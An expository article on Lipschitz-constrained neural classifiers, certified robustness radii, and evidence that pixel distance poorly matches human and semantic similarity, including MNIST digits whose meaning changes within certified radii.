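# Lipschitz constraints on neural classifiers and the choice of input distance

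## Lipschitz bounds, certificates and input distances

A Lipschitz constraint on a neural network limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. Researchers use these constraints on image classifiers mainly to guarantee that a small enough change to an image cannot change the predicted class. A stricter, two-sided version also stops the network from mapping very different images to the same internal features, which helps in detecting images unlike the training data. Both versions require choosing how to measure the distance between images.

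A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The network passes this list through a series of layers, and the last layer returns one score per class, which makes ten scores for MNIST. F(x) denotes the scores of image x, and the predicted class is the one with the largest score. Many networks then apply a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities but keeps their order, so the theory uses the scores before the softmax.

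In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. For example, on MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left about half of them correctly classified, while tailored changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and coauthors had independently found the same weakness in other classifiers, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial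 on the current theory.

### Distances and constants

A metric, or distance, is a rule d that gives a non-negative number for any two inputs. This number is zero only when the inputs are identical and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. On the number line, the usual metric is |x − y|.

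Most metrics on vectors in this field come from a norm, which measures a vector's length. The distance between two images is then the length of their difference. The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of squares, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value. In one dimension all three equal |x|, but on images they can differ widely. For example, brightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 2.8 in ℓ2, 78.4 in ℓ1 and 0.1 in ℓ∞.

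A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

with the output distance on the left and the input distance on the right. The function 3x has constant 3. The function |x| has constant 1, and its corner at zero does no harm. The function x² has no finite constant on the whole line, because it gets steeper without end, though between 0 and 1 its constant is 2. Something similar goes wrong in attention layers, the core of transformer networks. They multiply the input by itself, and Brau and colleagues point out that this leaves their sensitivity unbounded. Most other standard layers have a finite constant.

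A bi-Lipschitz map has a floor as well as a ceiling. There are two positive numbers μ ≤ ν such that

μ · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ν · d(x, x′).

The function 2x + sin x is bi-Lipschitz with μ = 1 and ν = 3, because its slope stays between 1 and 3. The function max(0, x), which is widely used in neural networks and called ReLU, is 1-Lipschitz but not bi-Lipschitz. It maps both −1 and −5 to 0, so no positive μ satisfies the lower bound.

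A "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores are Lipschitz. The map from images to labels cannot be Lipschitz unless it is constant, because the predicted label jumps from one class to another at a boundary.

### From one layer to a whole network

Suppose a layer f has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the next layer g has Lipschitz constant L₂. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs from f are at most L₁d apart, and g can stretch that gap by at most a factor of L₂. The composition g∘f therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most L₁L₂, and a network of K layers has one of at most the product of its layers' constants.

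Lower Lipschitz bounds multiply under composition, as upper bounds do. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026), a paper on invertible models of dynamical systems, states that composing a (μ₁, ν₁) map with a (μ₂, ν₂) map gives a map with lower bound μ₁μ₂ and upper bound ν₁ν₂. When layers can shrink distances, the guaranteed lower bound falls quickly with depth. If each of ten layers keeps at least half of every distance, the full network is guaranteed to keep only about a thousandth.

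A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed offset. The offset cancels in the difference between two outputs, which is W(x − x′). Any matrix acts as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are its singular values. Rotations and reflections preserve Euclidean distance, so the layer's Lipschitz constant in that distance is the largest singular value, known as the spectral norm. For example, a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and shrinks the other by half has spectral norm 3. Convolutions, the usual layers of image networks, are also linear, so the same holds once they are written as (very large) matrices. ReLU has constant 1, so it doesn't change the product of the layers' constants.

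Szegedy and colleagues calculated Lipschitz bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet that have weights. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, even before counting the network's contrast-normalisation layers.

That figure is an upper bound, and the true constant may be far lower. Take a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but the second layer undoes the first and the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if each layer's direction of greatest stretch lines up with the next one's. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) found that their bound for an ordinarily trained network was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. A search can miss the steepest point, so the real gap may be smaller. Replacing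 the global constant with a local one for the neighbourhood of each image would have gained only about another 13%, so most of the loss came from multiplying the layers' constants.

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The usual alternative is to control the layers during training. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network, however deep it is. Brau and colleagues call this by far the most common design. Spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights according to an estimate of their spectral norm, is one of several ways to achieve it.

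### The certified radius

A classifier with a known Lipschitz constant can supply a guarantee with each prediction. Let i be the predicted class of image x and j any other class. The margin M is the largest score minus the second largest. Adding a change δ to the image leaves the prediction unchanged as long as score i stays above every score j.

By the Lipschitz condition, the whole vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖ in Euclidean distance. How much can such a move narrow the gap between two of its entries? The most damaging move spends nothing on the other classes and splits itself evenly, lowering score i and raising score j by the same amount. A move of length s then shifts each of them by s/√2, so the gap closes by 2s/√2 = √2 · s. In symbols, the change in F_i − F_j is at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change while √2 · L‖δ‖ is smaller than M, that is, while

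‖δ‖ < M / (L√2).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this result in this form in 2018, and it is the Euclidean case of the main theorem in Brau and colleagues' tutorial.

For example, suppose the two highest scores are 4.0 and 2.2, and L = 1. The margin is 1.8, so the radius is 1.8/√2, or about 1.27. At that distance, the worst-case change lowers the highest score by 0.9 and raises the second-highest by 0.9, making both 3.1. Changing one pixel from fully black to fully white moves the input a distance of 1, so no change to a single pixel can alter this prediction. Changing two pixels this way moves it 1.41, which is outside the guarantee.

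Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove a version for every ℓp norm. The factor √2 becomes 2^(1 − 1/p), which is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞. L also changes, because it has to be measured in the same norm.

A large margin is informative only alongside L, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, leaving the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

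This method's advantage is that it needs little computation. Classifying the image already gives the margin, so the certificate takes only one more division. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, often makes the network harder to fool but gives no guarantee against untried alterations. Exact verification, which searches for a proof that no alteration within a given distance changes the classification, is NP-complete for common ReLU networks. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, so it needs many passes through the network, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

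The certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently classifies a 7 as a 1, the certificate guarantees the same error on every image within the certified radius. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has L = 0 and an unlimited radius around each one. Khan and colleagues cite this constant function as a known limitation of Lipschitz methods, and Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training procedure would produce it if the required radii were large enough.

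The standard measure is certified robust accuracy at radius ε, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. If a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and 60 of those 80 have a certified radius of at least ε, its certified robust accuracy is 60%. Large radii on misclassified images don't count. At ε = 0 the measure is ordinary accuracy. A classifier that always answers "cat" scores 10% at every radius on ten equally common classes. The product bound is loose, so some images without a certificate may still be safe, and the measure can understate a network's real robustness.

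### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

The derivation above did not use the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition. That bound is meant to help a network recognise that an image is unlike its training data. Researchers apply it to the features, the numbers that an inner layer passes to the final scoring step.

A network can learn to separate cats from dogs while discarding information that doesn't help with that task. It may well map a photograph of a lorry to nearly the same features as a cat, and no later step can then tell the two apart. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) attribute this problem, called feature collapse, to the fact that the network can ignore part of the input, which can even improve performance on the training distribution. The upper Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent feature collapse, since a map that sends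 every input to the same features satisfies it.

A lower Lipschitz bound prevents the feature map from merging distinct inputs. If a new image lies at least r from every training image, and the feature map has lower constant μ, then its features lie at least μr from the features of every training image. A method that estimates uncertainty from distances between features can use this separation. For this reason, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, ask for a lower bound, along with an upper bound that keeps meaningless pixel noise from changing the features too much.

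The two demands are in tension with a classifier's purpose, because it must eventually give thousands of different cat images the same label. Liu and colleagues themselves call strict preservation of distance impossible in practice and probably undesirable, partly because networks usually compress an image into fewer numbers than it started with.

### The distance inside the definitions

Every definition so far uses an input distance, and any metric is mathematically valid. For example, the distance could be 1 between any two different images and 0 from an image to itself. The Lipschitz condition is well defined with this metric, but a certified radius of 0.9 would cover only the original image, so the guarantee would be true but useless.

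A function's Lipschitz constant depends on how distance between inputs is measured. The logarithm has no finite Lipschitz constant on the positive numbers under the usual distance |x − y|, because it is arbitrarily steep near zero. If inputs are measured by |log x − log y| instead, the constant is 1. A metric does not have to come from a norm. For example, Luo and colleagues list the metric axioms for Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one piece of text into another.

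Brau and colleagues state that robustness and certification both require deciding what "small" means, and they give their definitions for a general metric space. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which applies the two-sided condition to feature extractors, uses separate symbols for the input and feature metrics and specifies neither. The choice of metric tends to come later and with less argument. Tsuzuku and colleagues adopt ℓ2 because it is one of the most common choices. Liu and colleagues assume a "suitable" metric on the data, and their example for sentences is similarity of meaning rather than the number of edits. But they use spectral normalisation, which corresponds to ℓ2, as Postels and colleagues point out. Postels and colleagues add that a fixed distance can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

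The default distance between images is Euclidean distance between raw pixels. Khan and colleagues say this distance is not meaningful for image data, so they compare images by their features. In their theorem, however, a prediction that is stable within ε in feature space is stable within ε/L in input space, and L still depends on how one measures distance between the original images.

A user would want a semantic distance, one that is small when two images mean nearly the same for the task and large when they do not. Pixel distance is an imperfect substitute. An image inside the certified radius may show something else, in which case the certificate guarantees the wrong label for it. An image that shows the same thing may also lie far outside the radius, where the certificate guarantees nothing.

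## Pixel distance compared with the similarity people see

An image can be closer in pixel distance to one that looks different than to one that looks the same. For example, a 32 × 32 greyscale image might consist of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If the pattern shifts one pixel sideways, wrapping around at the edge, most people would call the result the same picture. But every black pixel is now white and every white pixel is now black, so all 1,024 pixels differ by 1 and the pixel distance is √1024 = 32, the largest possible between two greyscale images of this size. A flat grey image, with 0.5 at every pixel, has no stripes but is only √(1024 × 0.25) = 16 away from the original.

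A small shift moves photographs less than stripes because photographs are smoother, so the stripe example is a worst case. Pixel distance can also be small between images that people read differently. For a white-on-black handwritten digit on the same 32 × 32 grid, brightening every pixel by 0.1 (ignoring that white pixels can't get any whiter) moves the image √(1024 × 0.01) = 3.2, and erasing a stroke of ten white pixels moves it √10 ≈ 3.16. The brightened digit is as readable as before, but erasing ten pixels can be enough to open the loop of a 9 so that it looks like a 4. A classifier that labels the original digit a 9 with a certified radius of 3.3 must also label both altered images 9.

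### Why the arithmetic goes wrong

The squared pixel distance sums the squared changes in the n pixel values, each calculated without using the surrounding pixels. Engineers often use this sum as the mean squared error (MSE), which divides it by n, or the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and reverses it so that higher means closer. All three rank the altered copies of an image in the same order, so evidence about MSE or PSNR also applies to pixel distance.

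Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list the assumptions behind using the sum of squared pixel differences to measure similarity. The positions of the pixels don't matter, because shuffling both images in the same way leaves the sum unchanged. Nor does it matter which image a given pattern of errors is added to, or whether an error is positive or negative, and every pixel counts equally. Wang and Bovik argue that none of these assumptions holds even roughly for human vision. To test the one about signs, they added a constant to every pixel of a photograph, then made a second copy in which the sign of that constant was random at each pixel. Both copies have an MSE of 400, a change of 20 steps per pixel on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, but the first is just a brighter photograph while the second is full of grain.

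Pixel distance handles stripes badly because it compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position in the other image, never with its neighbours. Suppose an image contains a white line, one pixel wide and m pixels long, on black. Erasing the line changes m pixels, which gives a distance of √m. Moving it one pixel to the side changes 2m pixels, because the old line goes dark and a new one lights up. The distance is then √(2m), so moving the line slightly counts as a bigger change than erasing it.

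The brightened digit's distance from the original has a different cause, the number of pixels. Changing each of n values by c gives a distance of c√n, which grows with the size of the image even when c is too small to see. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, counting red, green and blue for each pixel, so the distance is about 55c. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which makes it about 388c. Changing all of the photograph's values by 0.01, two or three brightness steps out of 255, gives a distance of about 3.9. Turning five of its pixels from black to white gives about the same distance.

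### Structural similarity

Wang and Bovik's best-known illustration uses altered copies of a photograph of Einstein. Six of the copies have almost the same mean squared error (MSE), between 306 and 313. Among these, brightening the picture or stretching its contrast did little visible harm, but noise, blur and heavy JPEG compression damaged it badly. Shifting the picture slightly to one side hardly affected its quality but raised the MSE to about 872. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that MSE can disagree with perceived quality, but not how often it does.

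The two authors also had an alternative to offer. They had helped to design the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares small patches from the same place in two images. For patches x and y with mean brightness μ, standard deviation σ and covariance σₓᵧ, it multiplies three factors:

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] · [2σₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)] · [σₓᵧ / (σₓσᵧ)].

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast. The third is the correlation between the patches, which is high when they are light and dark in the same places. The full formula adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero. Identical patches score 1, and the score of the whole image is the average over all patches.

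On the Einstein copies with equal MSE, SSIM roughly matches the similarity people see, except for the copies shifted sideways. The brightened copy scores 0.987 and the contrast-stretched copy 0.928, while the blurred copy scores 0.641, the JPEG copy 0.580 and the noisy copy 0.576. The shifted copies score lowest, at about 0.40.

SSIM fails on the stripes too. In a patch with as much black as white, shifting the stripes leaves brightness and contrast unchanged but makes the correlation −1, so the score is close to −1, the worst possible. Flat grey has no contrast, so the second factor and the whole score are close to 0. SSIM therefore rates the blank square as more similar to the stripes than their shifted copy is. Wang and Bovik acknowledge that this sensitivity to small movements is a drawback. They describe a variant that works on wavelet coefficients (local measurements of pattern at several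 scales) and gives the shifted Einsteins a score of 0.933.

### Asking viewers which copy is closer

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected about 484,000 human judgements to measure how often pixel distance is misleading. They used a two-alternative forced-choice test, in which a viewer sees a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and picks the version closer to the original. To test a distance in the same way, they counted the version with the smaller distance from the original as the one chosen.

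Five people judged each test example, and they often disagreed, so a distance's score on an example is the share of them who agree with it. If four of the five chose the left version, choosing left scores 80%. On average, choosing at random would score 50%, and a person drawn at random from the same group would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A distance can therefore score higher than people do.

| Source of the distortions | Pixel distance | SSIM | People |
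|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (noise, blur, shifts, warps, compression) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 80.8% |
| Made by small neural networks | 77.8% | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Enlarging images | 64.7% | 65.1% | 73.4% |
| Deblurring video | 58.2% | 58.6% | 67.1% |
| Colouring black-and-white images | 63.5% | 58.1% | 68.8% |
| Inserting frames between video frames | 55.0% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.1% | 73.9% |

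Pixel distance scores well above chance on average, and SSIM does no better. The gap between pixel distance's score and people's is widest for the traditional distortions, which include shifts and warps. Pixel distance scores lowest on video frames inserted by an algorithm, which can easily draw an object slightly out of place. Both results fit the arithmetic above. Distances computed from the features of trained networks, including Zhang and colleagues' learned distance LPIPS, score up to about 70% on average.

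In the forced-choice test, viewers can decide for themselves what "closer" means, for example by attending to colour and ignoring sharpness. As a check, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test that had right answers, in which viewers saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Methods that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses the data as its benchmark of low-level similarity. The qualification "low-level" matters because Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the meaning of the picture out of the judgement.

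The same gap appears in more recent measurements on whole images. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, compared distances with human quality ratings in five public databases, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On four databases, made up mostly of simple distortions such as noise, blur and compression, PSNR's correlation with the ratings was between 0.67 and 0.87. These values are fairly high, partly because adding more of the same noise both makes an image look worse and increases its pixel distance from the original. On the fifth database, which contains the output of restoration and generative networks, the correlation fell to 0.26 for PSNR and 0.36 for SSIM.

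Saini and colleagues also picked out 24,623 pairs of altered copies that differed in human rating but hardly at all in PSNR. PSNR chose the better-rated copy 48.7% of the time, which was expected because the pairs were selected for their nearly equal PSNR. The more important finding is that copies with equal PSNR can receive very different ratings. In one case, viewers rated a brightened copy of a photograph 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a blurred copy with the same PSNR 1.2. The new distance that Saini and colleagues propose agreed with viewers on 76% of the selected pairs, so the viewers' preferences were far from random.

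Satellite images seem to be harder still. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) describes an earlier study with 11,524 crowdsourced comparisons, in which PSNR and SSIM both did little better than chance.

### From similarity to meaning

A classifier needs a semantic distance, but that distance doesn't have to agree perfectly with human perception. The simplest test of whether pixel distance is close to semantic is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, with 50,000 training images and Euclidean distance, it labels 35.4% of test images correctly. Guessing would get 10%, so pixel distance carries some information about the class. Much of that information is probably about overall colour and background. In one often-repeated example, the closest training image to a horse's head on a dark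 background is a red car.

In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) say that nearest-neighbour classification with pixel distance "is never used". They show a portrait and three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted. All three copies are equally far from the original in pixel distance.

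In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) showed each of 45 people a photograph of a whole scene, then a blank screen for five seconds, then a second image for a fifth of a second. The second image was either the same photograph or a version that a generative model had rebuilt from the spots the person had looked at. The viewers judged 29% of the rebuilt scenes to be the same as the original. Those scenes had almost the same distribution of PSNR values as the rebuilt scenes that viewers rejected. DreamSim, a distance trained on human comparisons, did separate the two groups. But a statistical model with DreamSim and seven other measurements accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence against pixel distance than for any replacement.

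For images of text and charts, pixel distance barely indicates whether the content is correct. *IGenBench* (2026) compared generated infographics with human-made references and found a rank correlation of 0.08 between PSNR and the accuracy of the content, over 7,096 cases. A high correlation would have been surprising, because an infographic can be entirely correct with a different layout from the reference.

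A certificate has to cover the worst case, which none of these experiments searched for. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) searched for it in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They asked 399 people to label small images, and each person saw only one version of a set of images. To test Euclidean distance, they made two altered versions of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, both exactly 6 away from the original and both designed to fool a neural network. They began the search for one version from an image with high SSIM to the original, to keep the change inconspicuous, and the search for the other from an image with low SSIM, hoping to mislead people as well.

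People correctly labelled 93% of the originals and 89% of the inconspicuous versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. They correctly labelled 57% of the versions meant to mislead them, and were much less confident. The pixel distance was 6 in both cases, so it could not be used alone to distinguish a harmless change from one that hid what the picture showed.

Other norms matched human perception no better. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ limit), accuracy was 91% on the originals and 36% on the misleading versions. On MNIST, one of the researchers edited digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels. This is about 35 pixels, which gives a Euclidean distance of at most √35, or about 5.9. People gave the edited digits their original label only 3% of the time.

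The same paper also gives examples of small visible changes that produce large distances. Two CIFAR-10 photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated or shifted still look like the same dog and the same horse, but are at least 15.8 from their originals. An image that keeps its meaning can therefore be farther from its original than one that loses its meaning at a distance of 6.

### The case for small Euclidean balls

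Researchers know this but still use pixel distance because it takes little compute and is easy to analyse. It needs only one multiplication and two additions per pixel value. With Euclidean distance, a layer's Lipschitz constant equals its spectral norm, and Wang and Bovik note that the distance stays the same under rotations of the coordinates, including the Fourier transform.

Pixel distance is also a true metric, while the alternatives often aren't. For example, the distance 1 − SSIM violates the triangle inequality. Suppose three patches have equal brightness and contrast, the first and third are uncorrelated, and the second has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. The second patch is then at distance 0.29 from each of the others, for a total of 0.58, but the first and third are at distance 1 from each other.

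Learned distances are also vulnerable to attack. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed each pixel value in photographs by at most 0.05, which people can barely see. For nearly all the images they tried, this raised the LPIPS distance above the level at which people are supposed to notice a difference. Pixel distance doesn't have this weakness, because a change of a given length counts the same whatever its pattern.

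Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, offers the most important defence of pixel distance. He argues that researchers use small balls around labelled images mainly to avoid asking people to label every altered image. An image close enough to a labelled one can inherit its label. For this purpose, the distance doesn't have to agree with human perception and the changes don't have to be invisible, as long as the ball is small enough to contain no change of class. Goodfellow adds that this is a game for basic research and not a model of real attacks.

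Brau and colleagues' tutorial gives the example of a 1-Lipschitz network with a certified radius of about 0.24 on a CIFAR-10 photograph. A distance of 0.24 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by 0.0043, or about one brightness step out of 255. Concentrated on a single pixel, it changes the red, green and blue values by about 35 steps each. Neither change is enough to turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. Unless a photograph is already on the border between two classes, a label that is right for it is also right for every image within this distance.

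The 57% result shows that the defence clearly fails for CIFAR-10 at a distance of 6. Sharif and colleagues accept that it might be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but they tested no other Euclidean distance, so the defence starts to fail somewhere between 0.24 and 6. That range is wide, because the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared pixel changes, is 625 times as large at 6 as at 0.24.

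The limit is easier to locate for MNIST. Goodfellow reports that, excluding 1s, the closest two images with different labels are a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Adding random noise to a 4 moved it farther, by 4.8, but it was still a 4. The image halfway between the 4 and the 9 is 1.42 from each and can't be a clear example of both digits. So a ball of radius 1.42 around at least one of the two images contains an image that isn't a clear example of the same digit.

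These limits depend on resolution, so a radius means little without the image size. If every pixel in two images is replaced by a block of four identical pixels, the distance between the images doubles, although they look the same. A radius of 0.24 at 32 × 32 pixels therefore corresponds to about 1.7 at 224 × 224.

Small balls are safe because they contain so little, and they exclude even some changes that nobody would notice. Brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph by two steps out of 255 moves it 0.43, which is outside a radius of 0.24. The distance to the rotated dog is more than 60 times that radius. Enlarging the ball until it reaches the dog doesn't help, because the ball would then also contain a blank square of the photograph's average grey. Even a photograph with strong contrast, whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, is only 0.25 × 55.4 = 13.9 from that square.

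## MNIST digits that change meaning inside a certified radius

Small Euclidean balls around photographs do not contain images that people would label differently. On MNIST, however, researchers have proved robustness over much larger balls, and some of these contain digits that people read differently from the original. The guarantee is that the classifier gives the same label to every image in the ball, so it can hold even when the classifier mislabels those digits.

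A classifier can make two opposite errors near an image it labels correctly. It shows excess sensitivity if it changes its answer when the meaning stays the same, as AlexNet did with the pictures it labelled "ostrich", and excess invariance if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes. An upper Lipschitz bound limits only sensitivity, so a classifier that always answers "cat" satisfies it. For a linear map, the largest singular value limits sensitivity and the smallest limits invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that neither value determines the other.

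In an earlier paper, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, some of the same researchers (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed how much a good classifier can ignore. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers that can be converted back into exactly the same image. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A thousand of the output numbers were the class scores, and the classifier ignored the rest. They then combined the class scores of one photograph with the ignored numbers of a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

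The invertible network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152, so invertibility was not the cause. The 2018 paper attributes the effect to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to pick the right class but not for using all the evidence in the image.

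These changes had no size limit, which makes excess invariance easy to find. If a network misclassifies an ordinary 3 as an 8, that 3 counts as an altered version of any 8. It is harder to find a change of meaning inside the ball where a network is supposed to be robust.

### Asking people to relabel the digits

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter the meaning of MNIST digits. To alter an 8, for example, their program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, then picked the result closest to the 8 as a target. It then used one of two methods to move the 8 towards the target. The first method changed only a few pixels. It grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and kept only those that made a convincing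 new digit. Successful changes of this kind altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The second method moved every pixel towards the target by at most 0.3 or 0.4 (an ℓ∞ limit). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, someone can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background, so that the two look about equally bright. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 11.2, about four times the 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison.

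Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on the same new one. By this measure, the program changed the label of 55% of the digits when it altered few pixels, 21% at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Editing by hand changed 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The people were reliable judges, since all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

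Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the digits that the program had successfully altered and measured how often each network gave the same new label as people did. On unaltered digits, every network agreed with people 99% of the time.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, 0.3 per pixel | 56%† | 0% | 16%† |
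| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance 2 | 27%† | 5%† | 19%† |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 19%† | 27%† |

† The change is of a kind or size that the defence was not designed to resist.

ABS compares an image with what a generative model of each digit can produce, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white. ℓ0-Sparse defends against changes to a few pixels. All five defended networks agreed with people less often than the ordinary network.

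The size of that gap is uncertain because only about 21 digits changed label at 0.3, and the ordinary network's 33% is about seven of them. The gap also depends on which ordinary network is used. In the 2019 version of the experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that their undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the digits with few changed pixels, a lower share than ABS, and on none of the digits altered by up to 0.3 per pixel.

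A second experiment gives better evidence because it varied only the strength of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design against changes of increasing size, from 0 to 0.4 per pixel. The larger the changes in training, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) later found the same trend with their own network in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. On Tramèr and colleagues' hand-edited digits, its agreement with people fell from 80.0% to 57.9% after adversarial training at 0.3. Adding 500 altered digits, labelled by ten people, to that training raised agreement to 71.0% but lowered accuracy under ordinary attacks from 88.9% to 79.0%.

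The most direct test of a guarantee used a network by Huan Zhang and coauthors. They had proved that it gives at least 87% of the MNIST test digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's label 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it matched people's label 12% of the time. A network that always gave the original label would have matched people's labels about as often, because people gave a new label to 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

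The proof is correct, but it shows only that the network's answer is stable. The 87% follows only if the right answer is stable too. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe what users expect from "guaranteed" robustness as itself a potential security risk.

### Two classes on a line

An example with eleven inputs on a line shows why a network with such a guarantee must make mistakes. People label inputs 1 to 5 as A and inputs 6 to 11 as B. The data set contains only input 4 (an A) and input 11 (a B), and the network puts its boundary halfway between them, at 7.5, so it misclassifies inputs 6 and 7.

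| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | **11** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's label | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Network's label | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |

Both examples are 3.5 from the boundary, so certified robust accuracy at radius 3 is 100%. But inputs 6 and 7 are within 3 of input 4, and the network wrongly labels both of them A. Better training can't remove these errors without giving up the guarantee, because a network that labels input 4 correctly and keeps the same label up to a distance of 3 must mislabel every B within that distance.

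A radius below 2 avoids the contradiction, because the nearest B is 2 away from input 4. But it doesn't cover input 1, which is an A at a distance of 3, so a network could meet the guarantee and still label input 1 as B. No radius around input 4 includes every A and excludes every B. Tramèr and colleagues describe this trade-off between excess invariance, which a radius beyond the nearest change of label forces, and excess sensitivity, which a shorter radius allows.

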